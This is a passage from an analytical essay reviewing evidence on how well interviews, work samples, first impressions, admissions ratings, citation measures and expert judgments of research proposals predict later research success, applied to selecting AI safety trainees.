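The outcome in most of these studies is a supervisor's rating of overall performance. Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, argue that such ratings make good tests look weak because they depend on the rater as well as the worker. According to a commentary on their article, *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do?*, they found that common tests could explain 66% of the relevant variation in ratings, which would be equivalent to a correlation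 of 0.81. But the part of a rating that depends on the worker could include confidence or likability, which may impress every supervisor without making the worker a better researcher.

Sackett and colleagues also distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when trying their hardest, from typical performance over a long period. In the 1980s, US Army researchers had soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer filled in a checklist. Most people try hard for an hour under those conditions. A research sprint is similar, and so, to some extent, is a ten-week fellowship that may lead to a job. Neither shows whether someone will keep working on a hard problem for three years when nobody is checking.

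It is unknown how well work samples predict influence later in a career. Suppose a work sample has a correlation of 0.33 with performance in a first research job, and that performance has a correlation of 0.40 with influence ten years later. If the work sample predicts influence only through the first job, its correlation with influence is 0.33 × 0.40, or about 0.13. In 54 of 100 pairs of candidates, the one with the better score would become the more influential researcher. The correlation could be higher if the work sample measures something like research taste, which may matter more later in a career than at the start.

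### When candidates can use AI

Almost all of the studies behind these estimates took place before candidates could ask an AI model to do the task for them. Sackett and colleagues reviewed only established methods and said they were eager to see comparisons with newer ones, such as automatically scored essays and video interviews.

MATS's research-taste test shows how a few people misusing AI tools can distort the top of a ranking, where a program makes its decisions. MATS flagged 24 people for this, 6% of those who took the test, and on average they scored very well. If a program admitted the top fifth of such a group, and all 24 were in that fifth, they would take 30% of the places. MATS's figures don't show how many others it missed.

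Nanda lets all candidates use AI, so no one can gain an advantage by breaking a ban. A test that bans AI could also reward skills that are becoming less useful. But if AI does most of the task, the candidates' answers become more alike, and it is harder to tell who understands the work.

Suppose a take-home test has a reliability of 0.60 and a validity of 0.33. If AI assistance halves the differences in skill that show up in the answers, and the random error stays the same, the reliability falls to about 0.27 and the validity to about 0.22. The test would then predict performance about as well as the average cognitive test has in this century. A harder task might restore some of the differences if it depends on judgments AI can't yet make well, such as which result to distrust or which experiment to drop.

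The same problem is worse for written applications, because they take less work than a research project and AI can polish them in minutes. Having candidates explain their own project in a live interview would make it easier to spot those who don't understand what they submitted. Structured interviews have the highest average validity in the revised table, but Sackett and colleagues note that they are hard to use for screening large numbers of people. A program with 2,000 applicants would still have to choose whom to interview, probably based on their written answers.

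## How much can a first meeting or a few minutes reveal?

People often judge trainees on far less than a work trial. A senior researcher might form an opinion of how good a student is after talking for ten minutes at a conference, or a reviewer might do so after skimming an application. Psychologists test such quick judgments by showing people a thin slice of someone's behavior, usually a recording of less than five minutes, and checking what the viewers' ratings predict. The results look very encouraging for fast selection, but they depend heavily on what the viewers were predicting.

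### What thin slices predict

*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 independent results from 44 studies. In a typical study, strangers watched or listened to short clips and rated the people in them on qualities such as warmth, anxiety or competence. The researchers compared the average ratings with, for example, whether the person was lying, whether a patient was depressed, or what a supervisor thought of a therapist. The average correlation was 0.39, and all 38 results were positive.

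That correlation is higher than the 0.33 for work samples, which can take hours. But 16 of the 38 results were about detecting lies, which involves judging current behavior rather than forecasting, and none of the studies followed anyone's career. The correlation also describes the averaged ratings of a panel of viewers (the median study had 37), and averaging removes much of the individual error that would remain in a single interviewer's judgment.

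In the best-known finding, clips of under 30 seconds predicted about as well as clips of four or five minutes. The evidence for this is limited, because only eight of the 38 results used more than two minutes of footage, and the short and long clips came from different studies with different criteria. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* provides a better comparison because it used shorter slices of the same five-minute recordings. One-minute slices lost some predictive validity, but two of them combined lost relatively little for five of the six behaviors studied. Nobody in these studies watched for longer than five minutes, so neither result shows that a few minutes of observation predict as well as ten weeks.

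### Half a minute of silent teaching

For *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) cut three ten-second clips from videos of each of 13 graduate students teaching undergraduates. Nine women who had never met the teachers watched the clips without sound and rated each teacher on 15 qualities. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.76 with the ratings the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester. Ambady told Harvard Magazine (2001) that she "really did not expect any results at all".

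A second study, of 13 high school teachers, found a correlation of 0.68 with the principal's ratings. Physical attractiveness explained little of either result.

With 13 teachers, though, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.92. When Ambady and Rosenthal shortened the three clips of each college teacher to five seconds each, the correlation fell to 0.44, but at two seconds it rose to 0.71. Viewers can hardly have learned more from less footage, so most of that change is probably chance. The staff who supplied the college videos had also picked teachers with a wide range of student ratings. This selection, the opposite of range restriction, makes the correlation larger than it would be among ordinary teachers.

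A single viewer would have done much worse than the panel. The combined score had a reliability of 0.85 when averaged over nine viewers, but 0.36 for one. If the viewers' errors were independent, one viewer's ratings would have correlated at about 0.49 with the students' ratings, instead of 0.76. Given pairs of teachers, one viewer would then have picked the teacher whom students rated higher 66 times in 100, compared with 77 for the panel.

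The viewers agreed closely about how active and enthusiastic a teacher was (a reliability of 0.89 for the panel), but less about honesty or attentiveness (0.60). Ratings of optimism and confidence predicted the students' opinions best, with correlations above 0.8, while the correlation for honesty was 0.32. Energy and confidence are visible in how someone moves, but half a minute of silent video is unlikely to reveal whether someone can choose a good research problem.

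### Do people learn more from the teachers they rate highly?

In both studies of teachers, the viewers were predicting other people's impressions. Ambady and Rosenthal acknowledged that how much students learn, adjusted for their ability, might be the best measure of good teaching, but said such data were very hard to get. They relied on earlier research that seemed to show students give higher ratings to teachers they learn more from. The most cited review, from 1981, put the correlation between ratings and learning at 0.43.

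Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, checked this using 97 studies of courses with several sections. Each section has a different instructor, but all the students are assessed the same way, usually with a common final exam. If students learn more from instructors they rate highly, sections with higher ratings should also have higher exam scores.

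| Studies | Average correlation between ratings and learning | After correcting for the bias of small studies |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The correction matters because most of the studies were tiny. With five sections, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Two studies from 1953, each with five sections, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. The largest study, with 190 sections, found 0.04. A later paper, *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching* (Uttl, Cnudde and White, 2019), also examined whether each study's researchers had a stake in the ratings, for example because they had designed the rating form.

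Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. The intervals are also consistent with a weak relationship, and exams may not measure some of what a good teacher does, such as making students want to take another course. But the old figure of 0.43 looks much too high.

If the silent clips predict learning only through whatever students respond to when they rate a teacher, the correlation between the clips and learning is about 0.09. That is the clips' correlation with student ratings (0.76) multiplied by the ratings' correlation with learning (0.12). The result happens to match the estimate for New York's interviews of trainee teachers.

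The same problem affects other jobs. Ambady and Rosenthal cite an older study in which judges' liking for trainee psychiatrists predicted the trainees' competence better than a range of psychological tests did. But the competence ratings came from supervisors and peers, who may have liked the same people.

For AI safety trainees, a good first meeting probably predicts a mentor's rating or a job offer better than it predicts good research, because mentors and employers also judge partly on impressions. A program could therefore find that its interviewers' opinions correlate fairly well with mentor ratings and still know very little about who does the best work. For trainees who will speak to the public, though, making a good impression is part of the job.

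### Interviews with random answers

Unlike viewers of silent clips, interviewers can ask questions. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested how much this helps when interviewers ask whatever they like. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for one semester. They also gave each interviewer the student's earlier grade average and said it was the best statistical predictor available.

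One group of interviewers could ask anything, while two other groups could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In one of those two groups, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully halfway through and followed a rule based on the first letters of the last two words of each question. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes, and otherwise it was no. So "Do you study most evenings?" would get a yes, and "Do you study every weekend?" would get a no.

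None of the interviews broke down. Interviewers who got random answers were just as likely as the others to feel that they had learned a lot about the person, and their predictions were no less accurate. The interviews also seem to have made the predictions worse. Most of the interviewers also predicted the grades of a second student they had not met, and these predictions were much more accurate.

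| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Participant's prediction, without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Participant's prediction, with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In the second experiment, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one. This time the interviews made almost no difference. When the researchers revealed that half of the recordings contained random answers, 19 of the 32 students who had watched one of those guessed that it was genuine. In a third experiment, Dana and colleagues described the methods to 169 students and asked which they would want for making predictions. Of these students, 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

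Dana and colleagues think people can make a coherent story out of almost anything an interviewee says, so they feel they are learning something. They also think the irrelevant details lead people to put less weight on useful information.

They advise against using unstructured interviews for selection, which goes a little further than their experiments support. The interviewers were untrained students, and the first experiment had only seven sets of grades to predict, so a different handful of interviewees might have given a different result. Earlier grades are also an unusually good predictor of later grades. Nobody has an equally good record for a newcomer to AI safety, so an interview can do less harm to the prediction. Still, a reviewer who has a pleasant chat with someone after reading their code could easily give the chat too much weight. Structured interviews make this less likely.

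Dana and colleagues also describe a real admissions case from 1979, when Texas legislators forced the University of Texas medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, these students and those the school had originally chosen did not differ meaningfully in dropout, academic results, clinical work or honors.

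This is better evidence than most programs will ever have, because it includes people the interviewers rejected. Both groups went through the same training, so the benefits of admission can't explain why they did equally well. With only 50 extra students, the comparison could have missed a small difference, but the interviewers presumably believed they were detecting a large one.

### The illusion of validity

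The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noticed this kind of misplaced confidence in himself as a young man in the Israeli army, where he helped choose candidates for officer training. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight soldiers who did not know each other had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without anyone touching the wall or letting the log touch the wall or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who gave up and who lost their temper. They felt they were seeing each man's true nature, and they made confident predictions such as "He will be a star".

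Every few months, Kahneman and his colleague compared their predictions with the opinions of the commanders at the officer training school. The predictions were only slightly better than guesses. Yet when a new group of candidates arrived the next day, the two felt just as sure of their predictions as before. Kahneman called this the *illusion of validity*, by analogy with visual illusions, which persist even after people know about them.

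Kahneman gives no correlations. The predictions probably looked somewhat worse than they were, because the psychologists had already ruled out the candidates who seemed weakest. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with performance across all candidates, and the top-rated half went on to the school, the correlation among those admitted would have been about 0.19. Even a correlation of 0.30 would not have justified the psychologists' confidence.

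Kahneman and Tversky's proposed explanation, in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), is that people tend to predict whatever outcome most resembles their impression of a person, paying little attention to how common that outcome is or how accurate such predictions usually are. For example, observers who think a soldier looks like a leader at the wall predict that the soldier will be a great leader.

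A better prediction would start from the average and move toward the impression only in proportion to its validity. If the test has a validity of 0.20 and a soldier performs two standard deviations above average at the wall, the best prediction is that he will be 0.4 standard deviations above average as an officer, which is only a modest advantage.

Kahneman trusts quick, intuitive judgments when the situation is regular enough to be predictable and people have had a good chance to learn from their mistakes. Anesthesiologists, for example, find out quickly when something has gone wrong. Researchers who meet newcomers to AI safety get much worse feedback. It can take years to discover whether a newcomer was any good, and by then few people remember exactly what they thought at the first meeting. Researchers also hear far more about the newcomers who stayed in the field than about those who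 left.

### Sixty first meetings

An anonymous senior researcher tried to check how accurate their own first impressions had been. The results are in an appendix to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan. The senior researcher listed people they had met before 2021 and picked out 60 who were junior at the time and already motivated by AI safety. They then estimated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each person had seemed when they met and how promising that person seemed now. They often had to look up what the person had done since.

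On average, the rating had risen by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The researcher took this to mean that their first impressions were "calibrated but non-trivially noisy". The average change is weak evidence of calibration, though, because it would have been the same if the researcher had randomly shuffled the first ratings among the people rated.

The standard deviation is more informative. Most ratings were between 5 and 8, so a typical change of 1.37 points is large. If the changes followed a bell curve, the ratings of nearly half of the 60 people changed by more than one point, and about one in seven changed by more than two.

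How well the first ratings predicted the later ones depends on how spread out the ratings were, which the researcher didn't report. If both sets had the same standard deviation, s, and their correlation was r, the variance of the changes would be 2s²(1 − r). Setting this equal to 1.37² gives r for any assumed s.

| Assumed standard deviation of the ratings | Implied correlation | Chance that the person rated higher at first is also rated higher now |
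|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 70% |

Most ratings could fall between 5 and 8 under any of the three spreads, so the same data could come from someone who can barely judge newcomers or from someone who is quite good at it.

The researcher also found that people who made the best first impressions mostly stayed as promising or became slightly less so, while those with low first ratings varied more but tended to improve. This is *regression to the mean*. A very high first rating usually reflects both real promise and some luck, such as a conversation that happened to turn to the person's best subject, and only the promise reliably carries over to later ratings.

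For example, suppose the average rating is 6.5 both times and the correlation is 0.40. Someone who first seemed like an 8 was 1.5 points above average, and 40% of 1.5 is 0.6, so their expected rating now is 7.1. Someone who first seemed like a 5 has an expected rating of 5.9. Neither needs to have changed. A mentor who doesn't know about regression to the mean could easily conclude that the first person had coasted and the second had worked hard.

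The effect also works in reverse, so the people who look best now will, on average, have seemed less impressive at first. The two people the researcher now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average", and the researcher concluded that they were "pretty bad at identifying great people from a single meeting". Two people are too few to show this, though it may be true. Even if the correlation were 0.40, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the top two out of 60 had first seemed below average. If the first ratings were worthless, the chance would be three in four.

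The biggest flaw is that the researcher wrote down no ratings at the time and guessed years later what they had thought. They said they didn't take the results too seriously for this reason. People who know how things turned out often remember having expected it, which would make the first impressions look more accurate than they were. A few memorable surprises could have the opposite effect. The later ratings are flawed too, because they are the same researcher's opinions of people's promise, which first impressions may have influenced.

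A researcher could avoid the first flaw by writing down a number after each meeting, which would take a few seconds. Someone else could then judge the person's work a few years later without seeing the number.

### Rejected people who did well

Chan wrote the post because he thought newcomers were taking rejection too seriously, and he uses his own history as an example. At a workshop in 2015, the organizer told him he was probably not good enough at math to contribute to AI safety. He applied for internships at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and didn't get an interview either time. By 2023 he was on the team that tested AI models at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in the past year he had contributed to at least five papers he was proud of.

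Beth Barnes, who ran that team, had a similar experience. She applied for internships at big technology companies, and none of them interviewed her. One AI lab declined to continue her fixed-term role and offered her a very junior operations job instead. She got into a machine-learning bootcamp, though she thinks she probably scored below its usual admission standard on the coding test. There she found she wasn't much slower than people known for being good at coding.

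When Barnes later had to make hiring decisions herself, she was very uncertain about most of them, even after long work trials. She mostly wanted to know how fast people would improve, which was harder to see than what they could already do. How well they did also seemed to depend a lot on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she had given them.

Chan gives good reasons to expect first impressions to be inaccurate. A conversation of a few minutes contains little information, and explaining a research idea well takes practice that a newcomer may not have had. Many good researchers are introverted or awkward. Telling a student that they probably won't become a great researcher may also be just a statement of the base rate, since most people don't.

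But these stories can't show how often evaluators are wrong, because Chan collected them from people who had succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program with 100 places, and 50 of the applicants will go on to do important work. A program that chose at random would reject about 45 of those 50. A program with very good judgment might admit 25 of them. A quarter of the people it admitted would then do important work, compared with fewer than 3% of those it rejected, but the other 25 successful researchers could still tell stories like the ones Chan collected.

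## Can experts spot future leading scientists early?

To find out how often evaluators miss good researchers, someone has to check what everyone they rated was doing years later. No AI safety program has published such a follow-up, and most programs are too young for a long one. But researchers in medicine and economics have used old university admissions files to follow people for decades.

### Physicians who train as researchers

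MD-PhD programs in the United States spend about eight years training people as both physicians and scientists. Around 1,800 people apply each year and 700 start. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether what the programs knew about applicants predicted how they turned out. Its main dataset covers 4,659 graduates of 80 programs who had finished all their training by 2015. A smaller one covers 593 students at two medical schools, including 70 who left without both degrees. This second dataset also has the students' publications and the admissions committees' overall scores, which took interviews into account.

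The predictors included college grades, scores on the medical school admission test, and the time between college and the program. Brass and colleagues fitted a model to a random 70% of the people, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. This is a stricter test than the one MATS used for its own models.

The model could not predict who would finish within eight years, who would end up in a research-oriented workplace, or who would spend at least half their time on research. In the smaller dataset, adding the committees' scores did not help predict who would drop out or how much students would publish. Even the papers students wrote during the PhD did not predict where they later worked. Yet in an earlier survey, over 70% of program directors thought that gap years definitely or probably predicted whether a student would finish.

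Range restriction may explain these results, because the data include only students the programs admitted. Brass and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the committees' scores for admitted students may have been too similar to be useful. *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes* found that test scores did not usefully predict outcomes at Vanderbilt University, but it has the same limitation. The objection is weaker for college grades, which ranged from 2.09 to 4.00 in the national data. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths on grades or test scores also did not improve the predictions.

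The bar for success was also fairly high, so a modestly useful predictor could have failed to meet it. Brass and colleagues treated an AUC of 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value. In the national data, 80% of graduates worked somewhere that counted as a good outcome. At that base rate, a predictor with a validity of 0.33, the average for work samples, would have an AUC of only about 0.66.

The outcomes also have little to do with becoming a leading scientist. Any job at a university or a drug company counted as a good workplace, so a Nobel laureate and an unproductive lecturer would have been rated the same. The study is good evidence that grades and test scores don't predict which admitted students will stay in research, but much weaker evidence about who will be exceptional.

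### Economists, including the ones a program rejected

One top-five economics department kept summaries of all 344 applications to its doctoral program in 1989, and many of the applicants it rejected studied elsewhere. *Forecasting Successful Economics Graduate Students* (Krueger and Wu, 1998) found that Graduate Record Examination (GRE) scores, the identity of the applicants' referees and the admissions committee's ratings all predicted job placement, though with considerable uncertainty.

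*The Search for Economics Talent* (Grove and Wu, 2007) followed up on the same applicants 17 years after they applied. Two committee members had read most of the files and had each given a score from 0 to 9. Applicants whose combined score was one standard deviation higher were 16 percentage points more likely to have finished a doctorate. Among those who finished, applicants with similarly higher scores were 15 points more likely to have published in a refereed journal and 9 points more likely to have published in one of the four leading journals.

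The last result is the most relevant to finding exceptional people, because only 31 of the 174 economists in that analysis (18%) had published in a leading journal. It converts roughly to a validity of about 0.35, which is similar to that of a work sample, but the prediction covers a much longer period.

Selecting people by rating would still have missed many of the best. If ratings and later success follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.35, about nine of the 31 would have had ratings in the lower half. A funder who backed only the top fifth would have missed about 20 of them. The ratings may also predict success less well than that correlation implies, because a high rating helped people get into a top program, and the program may have helped them publish.

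A statistical model using facts from the file (test scores, referees and background) predicted each outcome about as well as the committee's ratings did. Combining the two usually worked better than either alone.

Some of the misses were probably systematic. *Lost in Translation?*, by Grodner, Grove and Wu, found that 44% of applicants who had studied in the United States had a referee who was a prominent or active economist, compared with 15% of those who had studied abroad. Yet 30% of the foreign-educated applicants started their careers in a top-100 job, compared with 20% of the US-educated applicants. Grove and Wu found that 80% of the foreign-educated applicants who later published in a leading journal had no such referee.

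AI safety programs could easily have the same blind spot. MATS streams ranked applicants much more often when they had a referee from an AI safety organization, and people who live far from those organizations have fewer chances to get such a referee.

### What a year of study adds

*What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?* (Athey, Katz and colleagues, 2007) studied 1,029 students who enrolled at five top economics programs in the 1990s. For three of the programs, it also used the admissions committee's ranking of the students. Students ranked 30 places higher got first-year grades about 7 percentile points higher and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to finish. But the ranking did not predict their first jobs, even when it was the only predictor.

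About 20% of students got a job at a top-20 department. Students whose first-year grades were 20 percentile points higher in both microeconomics and macroeconomics were 9.5 percentage points more likely to get one. Athey and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the courses taught useful skills, because the same abilities mattered for grades and for getting jobs, or because good grades made a strong first impression on the faculty.

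Even so, nobody could have forecast a particular student's career from these grades. Background and test scores explained about 2% of the variation in the rank of students' first jobs, and adding grades raised this to 6%. In 100 pairs of students, adding grades would raise the number of times you picked the one with the better job from about 55 to about 58.

GRE scores predicted placement among Krueger and Wu's applicants but hardly at all among these enrolled students. Athey and colleagues note that this could be an artifact of selection.

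Referees may know things about applicants that test scores don't measure. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (2022), Bai, Esche and colleagues analyzed 6,320 applications to a top economics program between 2013 and 2019. They combined referees' ratings and the wording of their letters into a subjective score, and GRE results into an objective one. They also recorded which applicants from the first three years became assistant professors. Both scores were correlated with getting such a job at a top-ten department, but only the subjective score was still correlated with it after they accounted for the rank of each person's doctoral program.

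This happened even though referees often gave the same applicant quite different ratings. Referees who wrote for several applicants were the most informative. They were less inclined to give everyone top marks, and their ratings were more closely related to test scores. A MATS mentor who has supervised 20 fellows may similarly give more useful ratings than one who has supervised two. An undergraduate degree from one of a few elite universities had a larger effect on placement than either score. Hiring committees can see where candidates studied and who recommends them, so some of these predictors may have worked by influencing the committees' decisions.

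### The best paper could be the first or the last

Jobs at top departments still depend on opinions formed early in a career. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) looked well beyond that early period. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years.

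Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper that person wrote. They call this the *random-impact rule*. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he ever published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but this was because they wrote most of their papers in those years. When Sinatra and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the timing of the most cited paper looked the same as in the real careers.

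If the rule holds in AI safety, a researcher who writes 40 papers has a 5% chance that one of the first two will be the most cited. Even a mentor who perfectly judged the importance of a fellow's first two papers would usually not have seen the fellow's best work.

The rule does not mean that all scientists are equally good. Physicists whose other papers were well cited also tended to have a more successful best paper, and differences in the number of papers could not explain this. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed a simple model:

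citations after ten years = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, which varies from paper to paper, and Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. A scientist with twice the Q gets twice as many citations from an equally lucky project.

Luck (p) varies more than Q, with a variance of 0.93 on a logarithmic scale compared with 0.21 for Q. A scientist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations as an average one, while a project one standard deviation above average in luck gets about 2.6 times as many as an average project.

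### How many papers does it take to see Q?

Averaging over many papers makes the luck cancel out. If someone has written N papers, the average of the logarithms of their citation counts measures log Q with a reliability of:

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/N)

The square root of this is the correlation between the estimate and the true log Q.

| Papers | Correlation with log Q | Chance that the scientist with the higher estimate has the higher Q |
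|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 91% |

Sinatra and colleagues report that the error in Q falls below 10% after 20 papers. Their published variances imply a typical error closer to 20%, so they may define error differently. At four papers a year, a researcher would need five years to write 20.

A three-month fellowship usually leaves time for one paper, perhaps two. The first row of the table overstates how much one paper reveals, because it assumes that the next ten years of citations are already known. Co-authors make it harder still to judge the fellow. A mentor can still learn things that a citation count can't show, such as how a fellow found a bug or why they abandoned an idea. But when a fellow's first paper does very well, the most likely explanation is some talent and a lot of luck, rather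 than exceptional talent.

Forecasts based on Q were also less certain than the model implied. Sinatra and colleagues used physicists' first 20 papers to predict what their *h-index* (the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each) would be after 40 papers. The actual value was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of the physicists, compared with about 95% if the model's margins of error were right and errors followed a bell curve. An earlier article, *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (2013), found that a different model for forecasting the h-index did much worse for scientists early in their careers.

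### What later researchers made of Q

*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), a paper by other researchers, reports that the random-impact rule also holds in creative fields outside science, and that one big success is not enough to give someone a high Q. The rule has exceptions, though.

*Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) finds that researchers' most innovative work, as opposed to their most cited, tends to come earlier than expected by chance. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) finds that the rule holds for scientists in general but not for tenure-line faculty in the years around tenure.

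Scientists' successes also cluster in time. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that Nobel laureates' three most cited papers were closer together than they would be in a random order. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) proposed a model in which people have periods of unusually high impact, and showed that the model reproduces the differences between scientists that Q was meant to explain. If hot streaks are real, a mentor could overestimate someone they meet during one, or underestimate the same person a year earlier.

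M. V. Simkin is more skeptical. Sinatra and colleagues had reported that Q ranked Nobel laureates better than total citations or the h-index. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, Simkin (2020) estimated from their graphs that there were 25 laureates among about 2,900 physicists. All 25 were in roughly the top quarter by Q, but only five were among the 25 physicists with the highest Q. The correlation between being a laureate and being in that top 25 was 0.19.

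Choosing 25 physicists at random would find a laureate about one time in five, so finding five is far better than chance. But the measure still missed 20 of the 25, even though it draws on whole careers. A program with only a few months of evidence will probably miss a larger share.

Simkin also doubts that Q measures the quality of someone's work. The data on creative careers showed almost no correlation between how many people had rated a book and how highly they rated it (0.02), and only a weak one for films (0.15). He concludes that a high Q may reflect skill at marketing. That is less plausible for science, where researchers have better reasons to cite a paper than its publicity. Still, a widely cited AI safety paper may have done little to make AI safer. A second article, *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021), reports similar patterns from a model with no talent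 factor, in which scientists cite papers partly by copying other people's references.

Sinatra and colleagues admit they don't know where Q comes from. It could depend on a scientist's education, institution or field, and the mathematics would be the same. If Q is a talent, a funder should look for people who have it. But if it comes partly from working in a good lab, the funder might do more by helping ordinary fellows get into one. The data also leave out people who quit research early, as many trainees will.

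### Do experts agree on what is promising?

All of this assumes that experts can recognize good research. If two experts disagree about whether a project is promising, at least one of them would be a poor judge of the person who proposed it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test Anthropic published in August, measured how much AI safety researchers agree.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 research proposals based on questions that human-written proposals might have been meant to answer. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in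 the other pair.

| Which preferences | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 19 | 83% |

At first, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Under the normal model, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. With reliability that low, one researcher's score could have a validity of at most about 0.3, whatever it was meant to predict. Allowing for sampling error, the true agreement could be about 58%, but even that would correspond to a reliability of only 0.25.

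Discussion helped only when the researchers were very confident, which they were in less than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues used recordings to identify why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, differences that more careful reading would not settle.

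The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 of the proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues call the accuracy of human experts. This figure measures agreement on relatively clear cases, and nobody carried out the projects to see which was better. An expert choosing between two ordinary proposals would probably do much worse.

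Experts might agree more than this under different conditions. The same AI model wrote all the proposals, and a filtering process had removed the weak ones, so they may have been unusually similar in quality. The researchers sometimes judged topics outside their specialty, and they had only 90 minutes for each set of 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But reviewers of fellowship applications often have no more than six minutes per application.

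A program could reduce the noise by averaging several independent opinions. Starting from a reliability of 0.09, it would need about ten researchers to reach 0.5, which is a lot of senior time to spend on one applicant.

Most AI models scored within the range that guessing would produce on the 92 pairs, some of them below 50%. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60% with the most computation and 48% with the least. The order of the two proposals often influenced the models' choices, and the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question. These results cover models available in August 2026, and later ones may do better. Until someone tests them, a program that uses a language model to screen applications, as MATS does, has little reason to trust the model's assessment of an applicant's research ideas.

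Judging a proposal is also different from judging a person. An AI model wrote all the proposals in *TASTE*, so nobody's talent was being judged. A good researcher may propose a weak project, notice the problem in the second week and switch to a better one, and a mentor working with them can see that happen. Mentors can also judge from dozens of small decisions instead of one document, but they may be swayed by confidence or charm, which a written proposal mostly hides.

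Experts also seem to disagree about fellows' work, since MATS's plan reviewers and mentors barely agreed about the same fellows. Programs that choose people by a research plan or a test of research taste should first check how often two of their own experts would give it the same grade.

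## What has early selection in sport got wrong?

Judgments of promise are easier to check in sport than in research proposals, because sports organizers record results at every age. Coaches and scouts have picked out promising children for decades, so researchers can compare tens of thousands of early choices with the adult careers that followed. They have found that selectors systematically overrate children who are slightly older than their teammates, and that adult success is often hard to predict.

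### From a birthday to better coaching

Youth sports usually group children by year of birth. If the cutoff is January 1, a boy born in early January plays against boys almost a year younger. He is probably a little taller and stronger, and he may reach puberty first, which widens the gap. A coach choosing a regional team picks him because he is the better player that day. The team then gives him better coaching and more games, so by the next selection he really is more skilled. A boy born in December may get discouraged and quit.

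Sport scientists call the resulting surplus of older children the *relative age effect*. In *Relative age effects across and within female sport contexts*, Smith, Weir and colleagues (2018) describe this sequence as the most common explanation based on data. Other causes probably contribute. For instance, some parents seem to hesitate to sign up a small child, and the effect may be larger where many children compete for few places.

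Smith and colleagues also summarize a 2009 meta-analysis by Cobley and colleagues, which combined 38 studies of 130,108 mostly male participants in 14 sports. Across these studies, there were about 165 players born in the first three months of the selection year for every 100 born in the last three (an odds ratio of 1.65).

| Group | Players born in the first quarter, per 100 born in the last |
|---|---|
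| Children | 122 |
| Ages 15 to 18 | 236 |
| Adults | 144 |
| Recreational players | 112 |
| Players just below elite level | 277 |
| Adult elite players | 142 |

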